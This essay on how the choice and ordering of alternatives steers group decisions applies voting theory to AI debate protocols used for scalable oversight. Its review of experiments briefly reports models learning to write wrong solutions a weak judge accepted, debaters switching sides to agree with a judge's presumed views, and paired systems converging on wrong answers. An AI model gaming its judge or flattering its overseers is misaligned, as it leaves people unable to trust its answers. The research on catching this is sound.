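A clerk who bundles policies can keep all of them in the debate and still influence the result. She might ask the flood committee, "Should the town hold the river back or give it more room?" Holding it back means the wall, while giving it room could mean either the wetlands or buyouts. Giving it room wins by 6 to 3, and the clerk passes the decision to an official who prefers buyouts. The official can choose buyouts and cite the six votes as support, even though six members would have chosen the wetlands over buyouts if asked.

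The Roman senator Pliny the Younger describes an argument over the same manoeuvre in his *Letters*. The consul Afranius Dexter had died violently in AD 105, and nobody knew whether he had killed himself, ordered his household to do it, or been murdered. The Senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen, who were his former slaves. Pliny proposed acquitting them, another senator proposed banishing them, and a third proposed executing them.

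The senators who wanted death and those who wanted banishment sat together as one side against acquittal. Pliny demanded a separate count for each of the three proposals. He argued that the two groups agreed only in opposing his proposal, acquittal, and would disagree with each other as soon as they had defeated it. He also argued that the Senate was being inconsistent, because it had made one senator propose different penalties for the freedmen and the slaves as separate motions, yet was willing to add together the votes of people who wanted different penalties for the same freedmen.

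His opponents replied that the Senate should first decide whether to punish or acquit, and then choose the punishment. Pliny compared this to the games, where organisers sometimes held one fighter back to face the winner of an earlier bout.

Pliny got his separate count, but it didn't help him. Acquittal had more supporters than either other proposal alone, so the senator who had proposed death switched to banishment, apparently to prevent an acquittal, and his followers went with him. Pliny doesn't say plainly which side won. Whitton (2010), in *Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, argues that it was banishment, and illustrates the point with invented figures of 45% for acquittal, 25% for banishment and 30% for death.

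Whitton's figures also show why both sides cared so much about how the votes were counted. If every senator had stuck to his first choice in a three-way vote, acquittal would have won with 45%. If the Senate had first voted on whether to punish, 55% would have voted yes. In a second vote on the penalty, the senators who had wanted acquittal would presumably have chosen banishment because it spared the freedmen's lives, and banishment would have won by 70% to 30%.

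Pliny presents his demand as a matter of fairness, but the separate count also gave his own proposal its best chance. On Whitton's figures, banishment was the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority preferred to each of the others. It would have beaten acquittal by 55% to 45% and death by 70% to 30%. Counting the two penalties separately could still have defeated banishment. Pliny was right that people who reject the same proposal may agree on nothing else, but a framer who separates the options isn't necessarily neutral.

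Under his opponents' plan, the same senators would have voted again on which option in the bundle to adopt. The flood clerk's plan lacks that safeguard. If the flood committee chooses to give the river more room and then votes on how, the wetlands win by 6 to 3. Bundling becomes a problem when the judges choose the bundle and someone else picks the policy from it.

### What "Leave" covered

The UK's 2016 referendum on European Union membership offered two clearly worded answers, but one covered far more policies than the other. Remaining meant roughly the membership the country already had. Voters who wanted to leave had one box to mark, whether they wanted to stay in a customs union with the EU, stay in its single market, negotiate a looser trade deal, or go without any deal.

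Nearly three years later, Parliament was still trying to choose. The House of Commons had rejected the government's draft deal by 230 votes in January 2019 and rejected it again on 12 March, as the Institute for Government's *Indicative votes on Brexit* recounts. On 27 March, MPs held a series of non-binding votes on other plans. They proposed sixteen, from which the Speaker chose eight. UK Parliament's *What's next for Brexit?* (2019) gives the results:

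| Motion | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory public vote | 268 | 295 |
| Customs union | 264 | 272 |
| Labour's alternative plan | 237 | 307 |
| Common Market 2.0 | 188 | 283 |
| Revocation to avoid no deal | 184 | 293 |
| No deal | 160 | 400 |
| Contingent preferential arrangements | 139 | 422 |
| EFTA and EEA (a form of single market membership) | 65 | 377 |

All eight motions failed. MPs could support as many as they liked, as The Spectator's *MPs reject every option* explains, so they did not have to choose between the similar plans. A second round on 1 April also produced no majority for any of its four options, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons holds second round of indicative votes* (2019).

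A majority of MPs might have accepted some form of leaving, even though every motion failed. Suppose the flood committee voted yes or no on each of its four policies, and each member said yes only to a first choice. The wall, the wetlands and buyouts would all fail by 6 to 3, and doing nothing would fail by 9 to 0, even though the wetlands beat every rival one-on-one. Similarly, an MP who would have accepted a customs union might still have voted against it in the hope of something better. The customs union lost by only eight votes, and more than a hundred MPs didn't vote on it. Two of the motions, revocation and the confirmatory vote, were not ways of leaving.

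The 2019 votes are better evidence about the 2016 question, because they show how many different plans the word "Leave" had covered. Voters in 2016 never compared remaining in the EU with any particular way of leaving it. Leave won so narrowly that if one Leave voter in 25 preferred remaining to a given form of exit, Remain could have beaten that form of exit head to head. But some people may have voted Remain because they feared leaving without a deal, and might have chosen a milder exit if the ballot had offered one.

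A bundle gives its debater an advantage too. If an AI argues for "more room for the river", it can answer complaints about the cost of buyouts by talking about the wetlands, and complaints about lost farmland upstream by talking about buyouts. Its opponent has to defend one wall, with one price and one location. The judge then compares a specific policy with the best features of two others, even though the town may not be able to get those features together.

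### Option Two

Henry Kissinger was Richard Nixon's national security adviser and later US Secretary of State. In extracts from his memoirs printed in Time's *Special Section*, he complains that government departments try to narrow a president's choices. A department required to present several options, he writes, will offer "two absurd alternatives as straw men bracketing its preferred option", which usually comes in the middle. A president who knew nothing could therefore please his departments by always picking Option Two.

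If the town's engineers wrote such a memo, they might offer three options: move the whole town to higher ground, build the wall, or keep repairing the damage. The wall looks moderate beside the other two. But if it would easily beat both of them, the memo gives the judge no more choice than a yes/no question would. Adding ten more bad options wouldn't change that, so the judge can tell very little about the list's fairness from its length. The judge needs to know whether any other option could beat the wall.

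The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (2013) collects other examples. Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts, in their history of the Vietnam War, describe policy papers that placed the recommended course, usually a modest increase in troops or commitment, between humiliating defeat and total war. Each increase looked reasonable beside those alternatives, and over the years the increases added up to an enormous war.

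In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal asked for 40,000 more troops in Afghanistan and presented this as the middle option, between about 10,000 and 85,000. The White House suspected the military was manipulating it. Officials had seen the same tactic in an earlier review that year, and according to the journalist Bob Woodward, everyone there "recognized this for the stunt it was".

Experienced leaders can spot a weak rival option and allow for it, but doing so causes other problems. A former White House official said that if a president cuts every request in half, planners who believe a mission needs 50,000 troops will ask for 100,000. The president then has to guess how much each number is inflated, and an honest planner gets half of what the mission needs.

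President Obama could at least write his own option. He sent 30,000 troops, a number between two of the options McChrystal gave him, and set a date for them to start coming home. A committee that can only name the winning debater can't do this. If its members suspect that someone chose "move the whole town" as the alternative to make the wall look better, they can vote against the wall but still have no way to choose the wetlands.

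A debate may also make a weak rival harder to recognise. In a three-line memo, moving the town looks absurd. A capable AI assigned to defend it would find towns that have moved successfully, give a sensible estimate of the cost and press the wall's defender on every weakness. The members might conclude that the wall had passed a hard test, when they had heard very little about the policy most of them would have preferred.

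Kissinger also saw a danger in giving a president a single recommendation to approve or reject, because a president who rejects it has no other plan to carry out. A committee asked "Should the town build a flood wall?" is in the same position. It can compare the wall only with the default, so the clerk doesn't even have to invent a bad alternative.

### Why have only two sides

In his 1957 address as president of the American Political Science Association, E. E. Schattschneider said that "the definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". The printed version, Schattschneider (1957), *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, contrasts politics with a college debate, in which the teams agree in advance on what the issue is. Political opponents can rarely agree on this, because whoever defines the issue gains power.

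In AI debate, as in college debate, both debaters accept the resolution and argue within it. The struggle over the alternatives still happens, but before the debate, and the judge may see none of it. In the flood example, the clerk can get any of three policies past a committee whose members know exactly what they want, which is more power than any debater gets from skill. "Supreme" is still a slight exaggeration, at least in that example, because no choice of opponents would let her get the town to do nothing.

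Schattschneider thought people had to reduce the alternatives. He argued that a modern society contains far more possible conflicts than it can fight out, and that a large conflict needs people to gather on two sides and set their other disagreements aside.

One reason to use only two debaters is that they have to answer each other. With four, each has three rivals to criticise, which makes twelve lines of attack instead of two. If the committee has time for eight short statements, two debaters get four each. Four debaters get only two each, too few to devote one to each rival. Some policies would probably go unchallenged because others looked like stronger rivals.

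Arguments are also easier to compare with only two sides. When the debate is only between the wall and the wetlands, the judge can compare their costs and risks directly. In a four-way debate, one debater might call the wall expensive compared with doing nothing while another calls it unsafe compared with the wetlands, and the judge has to work out how the two objections fit together. If each committee member then votes for a first choice, the vote is tied, with three votes each for the wall, the wetlands and buyouts.

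Higley and McAllister found some evidence that people find it easier to choose between two options. In the Australian referendum, 43% of voters said they had made up their minds a long time ago, compared with 35% in the general election the year before. They suggest that a fixed yes/no choice makes voters more certain. But voters who are certain can still be badly informed, and only about half the electorate understood how the Governor-General got the job.

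Studies of presidential advisers support both views. *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making* warns that a group can become paralysed when each member pushes a different policy. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, argues that a president should make sure advocates cover the whole range of interesting options. The two conflict less than they first seem to, because George's advocates work under a president who manages the argument and makes up for differences in their resources, while the paralysed group has nobody to stop each member from pressing a favourite.

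The practical arguments for two sides are good, but they mostly support hearing two policies at a time. They don't justify limiting the committee to two policies altogether, and they don't help anyone choose which two. Even a completely honest clerk could easily choose badly. If she drew two of the four policies at random, she would miss the wetlands half the time, since three of the six possible pairs include them. For a random draw from n policies, the chance of including the best one is 2/n, which is one in five when there are ten policies.

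The town could keep the advantages of two sides by holding three debates, with each winner facing the next policy. The wetlands would win here whichever debate they entered. Three debates would take three times as much of the members' attention, which is much scarcer than the AI systems' time. One debate between two sensible proposals is enough to decide where to put a bench, since leaving out the third-best location does no lasting harm. A flood wall could stand for fifty years, so the committee can probably spare two more evenings to choose the right policy.

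## How AI debate protocols choose the two sides

In the flood example, the clerk chose two policies and told each AI which one to defend. Researchers who test AI debate often do the same, but some let the AI systems make part or all of that choice. Most of their designs fall into four types:

| Design | Who picks the first answer | Who picks the second answer | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|
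| Assigned sides | The experimenter | The experimenter | Which answer is right |
| Open debate | One debater, from two on offer | Nobody (the opponent gets the one left over) | Which answer is right |
| Own positions | One debater | The other debater | Which answer is right |
| Proposer and critic | The proposer, who writes it | Nobody (the critic only agrees or disagrees) | Whether the proposed answer is right |

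The framer has less power in each successive row of the table. A clerk who assigns the sides controls both policies, but when the debate has a proposer and a critic, she controls only the question. Researchers have compared judges' accuracy under these designs, but nearly always on questions where someone has made sure the right answer is available.

### Assigned sides

The instructions in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) are typical of this design. They tell each AI debater that the question "has a single correct answer", give it one of two possible answers, and require it to defend that answer until the end. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which also assigned the answers, human judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't see, so debate may have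 helped partly by showing the judges more of the text.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a newer test without a hidden text. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people judged. In the main debate version, the share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. With a single consultant, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

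The judges in the debate group started below 50%, perhaps because the researchers had deliberately included many people with false beliefs about the topic. Guessing alone would have raised them to 50%, so their final score of 57.6% is only a modest success. The results for groups are more encouraging for a committee of nine. When the researchers combined several judges' votes and gave more weight to the confident ones, the share of correct verdicts rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate helped AI judges less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%.

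The researchers also worried that models trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position and express it in different words, so they told each debater to argue consistently for one position. This makes the experiment cleaner, but a committee would want to know if its two advisers had started to agree.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people had already made up their minds. They asked 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, whether particular claims were true. Across 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, with a gain of about seven points in each group. Across 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptical ones more accurate.

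Consultancy looks weak in these experiments partly because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. In the data from Rahman and colleagues, judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the right answer and about 37% when it argued for the wrong one. On those figures, a consultant that argued for the right answer 70% of the time would have done as well as debate. This estimate is probably slightly too favorable to consultancy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that judges caught fewer errors when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer itself, probably because those questions were harder.

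Having the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time is a reasonable test of an adviser that no one has grounds to trust. But if a town's AI adviser is usually right, adding an opponent will help less than these experiments suggest.

### Letting the debaters choose

Kenton and colleagues also studied open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and its opponent has to defend the other. They reused their existing debates for this. They asked the model each question directly, then treated the debater assigned the model's preferred answer as the one that had chosen freely.

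The model preferred the right answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Compared with a consultant that had chosen its own answer, open debate made judges much more likely to notice when the model preferred the wrong answer, but somewhat less likely to accept the right answer when the model preferred it. An official who uses open debate would therefore accept fewer bad recommendations but also reject more good ones.

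The debater still had only two answers to choose from, because the researchers paired the correct answer to each question with a random wrong one. A flood debater with the same freedom could choose the wall over doing nothing, but it couldn't propose the wetlands.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the two sides from the AI systems' own answers. Two systems answered difficult multiple-choice questions separately, and the researchers kept about 620 questions on which the two disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate version, each system defended its first answer for five rounds. Weaker AI judges picked the right answer 49.2% of the time after these debates, 57.0% when they read a separate case from each system with no exchange between the two, and 62.1% when the systems worked together to find the source of their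 disagreement and could change their answers. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than this cooperative method.

Cooperation can also lead the systems to abandon the right answer. The two systems nearly always ended in agreement, and one of the judges accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, although it could still read the abandoned answer in the transcript. That judge was right only about 62% of the time, so the systems must often have agreed on the wrong answer even though one of them had started with the right one. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

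A debater that can choose its side might also pick the one the judge already favors. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured four models' views on 145 moral dilemmas and other contentious questions, then had each model choose a side to defend after reading a description of a judge who was likely to hold the opposite view. The models often switched to the judge's side. If the flood debaters knew that the committee's chair wanted a wall, both might ask to defend one. Withholding information about the judge may be a simple remedy, because the models rarely switched sides without it.

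Assigning the sides prevents this kind of flattery, but it gives the framer another advantage. Carro and colleagues also found that models were more persuasive when they defended a view they already held. A clerk who wanted the wall could have a model that favoured the wall defend it, and have a model that didn't favour the wetlands defend them. The committee can guard against this by holding the debate twice, with the debaters swapping sides.

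### A proposer and a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses one answer instead of two. A proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. Both then argue in front of a weaker AI judge, which decides whether the solution is correct. Because the critic can agree, both sides may be right or both may be wrong. For comparison, the proposer also defends its solution without a critic.

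Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of their scores for identifying correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that accepts everything does badly on this measure. They tested five pairings, each with a stronger model debating and a weaker one judging. Debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections independently. The judges had done this checking in 91% to 100% of the correct post-debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the figure was 16% to 53%, and the judges tended to summarise what the critic had said. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests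 on only five pairings.

If they are right, the flood committee would have to check critics' objections itself. When a critic objects that the wetlands plan relies on an old soil survey, for example, a member would learn much more about the plan by looking up the survey's date than by merely noting that the critic disagreed.

The size of the benefit also depends on the judge. For one successful pairing, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge received simpler instructions, and to 3.3 when the judge was as strong as the debaters. In both cases the judge was better at assessing a solution without a critic, so the critic helped less.

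Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed the later rounds on the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. If the flood committee has time for eight short statements, it could hear one proposal and one critique for each of its four policies instead of a longer debate about two. If later rounds add as little to policy debates as they did here, the short exchanges are better because they leave no policy out.

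In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a proposer and a critic to train a model on mathematics, with a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Without the critic, the model gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy by about two points.

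In early runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time, so the judge must have been rejecting many correct solutions. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. A word limit might not be enough in a policy debate. A critic attacking a correct solution to a mathematics problem has to invent an error, but every flood policy has real drawbacks, so a critic that gains from rejections could talk the committee out of the best policy without saying anything false.

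### When neither side has the best policy

For a debate to give the town the best policy, that policy has to be one of the two sides, and the judge has to pick it. Let p be the probability that the best policy is one of the sides, and a the probability that the judge picks it when it is. The overall chance of success is then

p × a

The accuracy figures for assigned, open and own-position debates are estimates of a, because the researchers made p equal to 1 by ensuring that one side was correct. They wrote one true statement for each pair, paired the correct answer with a wrong one, or removed questions that neither debater had answered correctly. The instructions in *Confirmation bias* (2025), another experiment on overseeing AI, likewise told people that only one of the two choices could be correct. This is a sensible way to test a judge, because a judge can't choose a correct answer that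 neither side offers. But a town can't check beforehand that its two sides include the best policy.

Suppose there are six policies and the clerk draws two at random. Then p, the chance that the best policy is one of the two debated, is 2/6, and even a perfect judge picks the best policy only a third of the time. A judge who is right 70% of the time, like those who heard the COVID-19 debates, picks it 23% of the time. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time, the figure from the experiment with 507 judges, picks it about 19% of the time, compared with 17% if the town chose one of the six at random.

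Letting the debaters choose their own policies could help much more than improving the judge. Suppose each debater independently has a 50% chance of finding the best of the six policies. Both find it a quarter of the time, in which case the judge is certain to pick it. Half the time only one finds it, and a judge who is right 70% of the time picks it in 70% of those cases. The chance that the best policy wins is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 60%. If the debaters are copies of one model and always choose the same policy, the chance falls to 50%, which is still more than twice the 23% from a random pair.

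The formula counts the second-best policy as a complete failure. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, avoid this in a mathematical model of debate. They give each answer an error, which measures how far it is from the truth, and judge a debate by the error of the winning answer. The debate's designer picks the question and the list of permitted answers, and both debaters choose from that list. Even perfect debaters and a perfect judge can't bring the error below that of the best answer on the list.

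How much the town loses from a poor list depends on how good the other answers are. Suppose the wetlands are worth 100 points to the town, buyouts 90, the wall 60 and doing nothing 0. If the clerk draws two policies at random and a perfect judge picks the better one, the town gets 90 points on average, even though it misses the wetlands half the time. If the other three policies are worth 10 points each, the average drops to 55. A random pair is therefore tolerable when several policies are nearly as good as the best one, but much worse when one policy is far better than the rest.

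A judge could limit the damage by noticing that both sides are poor and asking for other options. Debate experiments provide little evidence on whether judges would do this. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, judges who read two separate cases could answer "Neither", but the researchers had kept only questions on which one system was right, so "Neither" was never correct.

The closest evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions. They told nine models to abstain if no option was valid and warned them that a wrong choice would lose a point. The models still chose a wrong option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases, with GPT-5 at 11.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 20.7%. Ignorance explains only a little of this, since Claude Sonnet 5 chose a wrong option on 19.4% of the questions it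 had answered correctly every time when the right option was present.

On questions it could reliably solve, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and 9.1% of the time when the prompt added that there might be no valid option. Changing the size of the penalty had little effect. A framer who uses an AI judge should therefore state in the prompt that both sides may be wrong.

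Models seem to do worse at this outside mathematics. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option in 14.4% of mathematics cases but 46.5% of cases from a mix of subjects, though the two tests also differed in other ways. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern in 28 older models. When "none of the above" was the correct answer, performance fell by 14.6% in mathematics and 48.1% in business ethics. A choice between flood policies is probably closer to business ethics, because several options can look partly right.

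Debate could make this problem better or worse. If both debaters defended poor policies, each would have a reason to expose the faults in the other's policy, which might lead the judge to doubt both. But each would also argue skilfully for its own policy, whereas nobody argues for the options in a multiple-choice question.

### Facts and values

The flood committee's members disagree about which policy is best. In a debate between the wall and the wetlands, p is 1 for the six members who rank one of those first and 0 for the three who prefer buyouts. The members might accept the same estimates of cost and safety and still disagree, because some care more about keeping families in their homes and others care more about protecting them from floods. Someone must decide what counts as best for the group, such as the Condorcet winner, before the formula can use a single p for the whole committee.

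The value of a is also harder to measure. Carro and colleagues couldn't calculate their judge's accuracy because the dilemmas had no agreed answers, so they could measure only its consistency. When different debaters argued the same two positions on a question, the AI judge chose the same position about 85% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. One side may also have usually had the better arguments, and it is hard to tell which explanation is right without agreed answers.

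Researchers want to use debate on questions of this kind. Kenton and colleagues include value judgments and trade-offs among the tasks that most need methods like debate, because nobody has a list of correct answers to train on. Their experiments used mathematics, where they could check the results. Elasky and colleagues hope debate will help with less clear-cut tasks by bringing out hidden assumptions, but they say their experiments don't test this.

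The results from factual questions should carry over best to the factual disputes within a policy choice, such as how much water the wall would send downstream. A member who opposes the wetlands because she wrongly thinks they would take thirty years to work may change her vote if a debater shows her evidence that the true figure is five. But a debater may have no mistake to correct if she opposes them because she doesn't want the town to flood any farmland.

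## Choosing the order of a series of debates

When the winner of each debate faces the next policy, the wetlands win in any order only because they beat every other policy head to head. A small change in the flood committee's rankings would let the clerk choose the winner. Suppose the three members of the buyout bloc decide that the wetlands would take too long to work, and make the wall their second choice:

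| Bloc | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall bloc | wall | wetlands | buyouts | nothing |
| Wetlands bloc | wetlands | buyouts | wall | nothing |
| Buyout bloc | buyouts | wall | wetlands | nothing |

Doing nothing still loses every debate by 9 to 0. Among the other three, the wall beats the wetlands, the wetlands beat buyouts, and buyouts beat the wall, each by 6 to 3. This is a majority cycle, in which the committee as a whole has no consistent ranking even though every member does.

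The clerk can put the three policies in three different orders:

| First debate | Winner | Second debate | What the town gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetlands against buyouts | Wetlands | Wetlands against wall | Wall |
| Buyouts against wall | Buyouts | Buyouts against wetlands | Wetlands |
| Wall against wetlands | Wall | Wall against buyouts | Buyouts |

The policy that enters last always wins, because the first debate has eliminated the only policy that could beat it. A clerk who wants the wall to win just has to save it for the second debate. She hasn't hidden any option or slanted any question, and the minutes will show two clear majorities.

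Whichever policy wins, six members would have preferred another. When the committee's majority preferences form a cycle, it has no majority choice for the clerk to override, so whoever sets the order of the debates decides which policy wins.

### From almost any policy to almost any other

With three policies in a cycle, the clerk can get any of the three. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) proves that she can get almost any policy when policies vary continuously in at least two ways, such as money for a wall and money for buyouts.

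The theorem treats each policy as a point on a map. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. The theorem also requires that no policy is unbeaten, which is almost always true with two or more dimensions. Then for any two policies x and y, there is a finite chain

x = a₀, a₁, a₂, …, a_K = y

in which a majority prefers each policy to the one before it. If the clerk knows everyone's ideal point, and members vote for the policy they prefer each time, she can start at x and use the chain as her agenda. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences.

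Suppose the flood committee is dividing money between a wall and buyouts. Three thrifty members want to spend $10 million on each. Three others want $18 million for the wall and $10 million for buyouts, and the last three want the reverse. The clerk starts from a moderate package and makes four proposals:

| Proposal | Wall | Buyouts | Who prefers it to the previous package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $12m | $12m | |
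| 1 | $15m | $15m | Wall and buyout blocs |
| 2 | $15m | $6m | Thrifty and wall blocs |
| 3 | $6m | $6m | Thrifty and buyout blocs |
| 4 | $21m | $21m | Wall and buyout blocs |

Every proposal passes 6 to 3. The committee ends up spending $42 million, although no member wanted to spend more than $28 million. All nine members would rather have kept the package they started with.

To find such a proposal, the clerk picks two blocs, which together make a majority, and draws a line through their ideal points. The current policy's reflection across this line is exactly as far from each ideal point as the policy is. A proposal slightly nearer the line than the reflection is closer to both ideal points, so both blocs vote for it. The three blocs give her three lines, and at least one of them always lets her move the policy further from the middle.

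She can repeat this until the policy is so far out that almost any moderate proposal would beat it. Then she proposes the policy she wants. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains the same construction for any odd number of voters. It uses median lines, which have no more than half the voters' ideal points on either side, instead of a line through two blocs. If all the median lines cross at one point, that point is unbeaten and the clerk can't move the policy away from it. Otherwise she can keep moving the policy outward forever.

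The theorem doesn't limit how many votes this takes, and Feld and colleagues show that it can take a great many. They use the yolk, which is the smallest circle that touches every median line. If its radius is r, a single vote can move the policy at most 2r further from the yolk's centre, so a policy that starts at distance d can be at most

d + 2kr

from the centre after k votes. In the budget example, r is about $2.3 million, which is why four votes were enough to produce an absurd result. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of opinion in most groups, especially large ones. The clerk would then need a long series of proposals that swung wildly back and forth, and somebody would probably ask what she was doing.

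Moving a policy towards the centre is much easier and never takes more than two votes. A rule against large changes also restricts the clerk mainly when she is moving the policy outward. In one example, where r is 1 and a proposal can differ from the current policy by at most 6, a policy already 10 from the centre can move outward less than a third as far as it could without the rule.

### A flying club and two subcommittees

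Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried out agenda control on a flying club they belonged to, which was choosing what aircraft to own. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. The members disagreed strongly about these and would meet only once, to decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott, who had a chance to shape the agenda, designed one to lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet.

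A club can't compare hundreds of fleets in pairs. Levine and Plott therefore treated an agenda as a series of splits, in which each vote divides the remaining options into two groups and discards one of them, until a single option is left. A member has to choose between groups without knowing which option will finally emerge. They assumed that each member would follow one of three rules:

1. Vote for the group that contains your favourite option.
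2. Vote against the group that contains your least favourite.
3. Vote for the group whose options you like better on average.

Someone who knows roughly how the members rank the options, and how many of them follow each rule, can predict the votes and choose the splits accordingly. Suppose the flood clerk first asks the committee to choose between the wall and "more room for the river", which covers the wetlands and buyouts. If everyone follows the first rule, more room wins 6 to 3, and the wetlands then beat buyouts. If everyone follows the second, the buyout bloc votes for the wall to avoid the wetlands, and the wall wins 6 to 3. Under the third rule, the buyout bloc's vote depends on whether it likes the wall more than it likes buyouts and the wetlands on average.

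The clerk who wants the wall therefore needs to know how members decide their votes as well as what they want. If she expects each member to vote for the side that includes their favourite, she should put buyouts on one side and the wall and wetlands together on the other. The pair wins 6 to 3, and then the wall beats the wetlands.

The club made only one decision, which can't show what members would have chosen under a different agenda. Levine and Plott also ran experiments with laboratory committees, which usually chose the option the agenda was designed to produce. They concluded that controlling the agenda can be enough to control a group's decision, but that nobody yet knew in how wide a range of circumstances.

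In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob (2017) later showed that a framer may not need a cycle. They had groups of ten Caltech students choose one of fifteen options, with payments that gave each student a different ranking. Option A was the Condorcet winner for the whole group. The experimenters split each group and the options between two subcommittees, each of which chose one option by majority vote. The whole group then chose between the two winners.

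In each trial, the experimenters wanted the group to choose a particular option other than A. To eliminate A, they sent it to a subcommittee in which most members preferred something else. The group chose the intended option in 27 of 30 trials and chose A only once.

Afterwards, 80% of the students thought the results of this procedure accurately reflected the group's preferences, and 55% thought it was fair. In another version, a subcommittee could consider a proposal only if the subcommittee's chairperson seconded it. The experimenters got the outcome they wanted in 10 of 30 trials, but only 15% of the students called this version fair. Students seem to have objected to the visible power of the chairperson and overlooked the much greater power of whoever assigned the members and options.

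The 55% is only a small majority. The students also didn't know each other's preferences, so they had little chance of detecting the manipulation. A real committee may know more. But if the flood committee splits up to hear two debates at once, its members probably won't think to ask why the clerk sent them to one room rather than the other.

### Choosing each debate after the last verdict

Members can resist the clerk by thinking ahead. Suppose she announces that the wetlands will face buyouts first and that the winner will face the wall. The wetlands bloc can see that if the wetlands win the first debate, they will lose to the wall, which the bloc ranks third. It does better to vote for buyouts, which would beat the wall. If everyone thinks this way, buyouts win both debates and the clerk's plan fails.

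But a clerk who expects members to think ahead can change the order. If buyouts face the wall first and the wetlands enter last, members will realise that the wetlands would beat buyouts but lose to the wall. The first vote is therefore a choice between the wall and the wetlands, and six members prefer the wall, so it wins. The clerk needs a different order when members think ahead, but here she can still decide the outcome.

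With more policies, an order fixed in advance can limit what the agenda setter gets from far-sighted members. Economists and political scientists long found this reassuring. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that the limit mostly disappears if she can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote.

In the model, the group always has a current policy. In each round, the agenda setter proposes an alternative and a majority decides whether it replaces the current policy. The policy that stands after the last round takes effect. The setter can bring back a policy that lost earlier, but she can't make binding promises about future proposals. Everyone knows everyone else's preferences and correctly anticipates how later rounds will go.

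Suppose the flood committee has provisionally chosen buyouts and has two rounds left. The clerk ranks the wall first, then the wetlands, then buyouts, then doing nothing. She proposes the wetlands. Members reason backwards:

1. If the wetlands pass, the clerk will propose the wall in the last round, and the wall will beat the wetlands.
2. If the wetlands fail, buyouts remain. The clerk can't replace them with the wall, so in the last round she will propose the wetlands again, and the wetlands will beat buyouts.
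3. The first vote is therefore really a choice between the wall and the wetlands, and six members prefer the wall.

The wetlands pass, and then the wall replaces them. The buyout bloc sensibly voted against its own favourite, because keeping buyouts would have led to the wetlands, its third choice. The town gets the wall even though six members prefer the policy they started with.

Ali and colleagues give an example with four policies in which the outcome is even worse for the voters:

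| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The group starts at z. If the setter has to fix her proposals in advance, the best she can get from far-sighted voters is x. If she can choose each proposal as she goes, she proposes y, then x, then w, and all three pass. All three voters prefer z to w, but they can't get back to z because only the setter can propose it.

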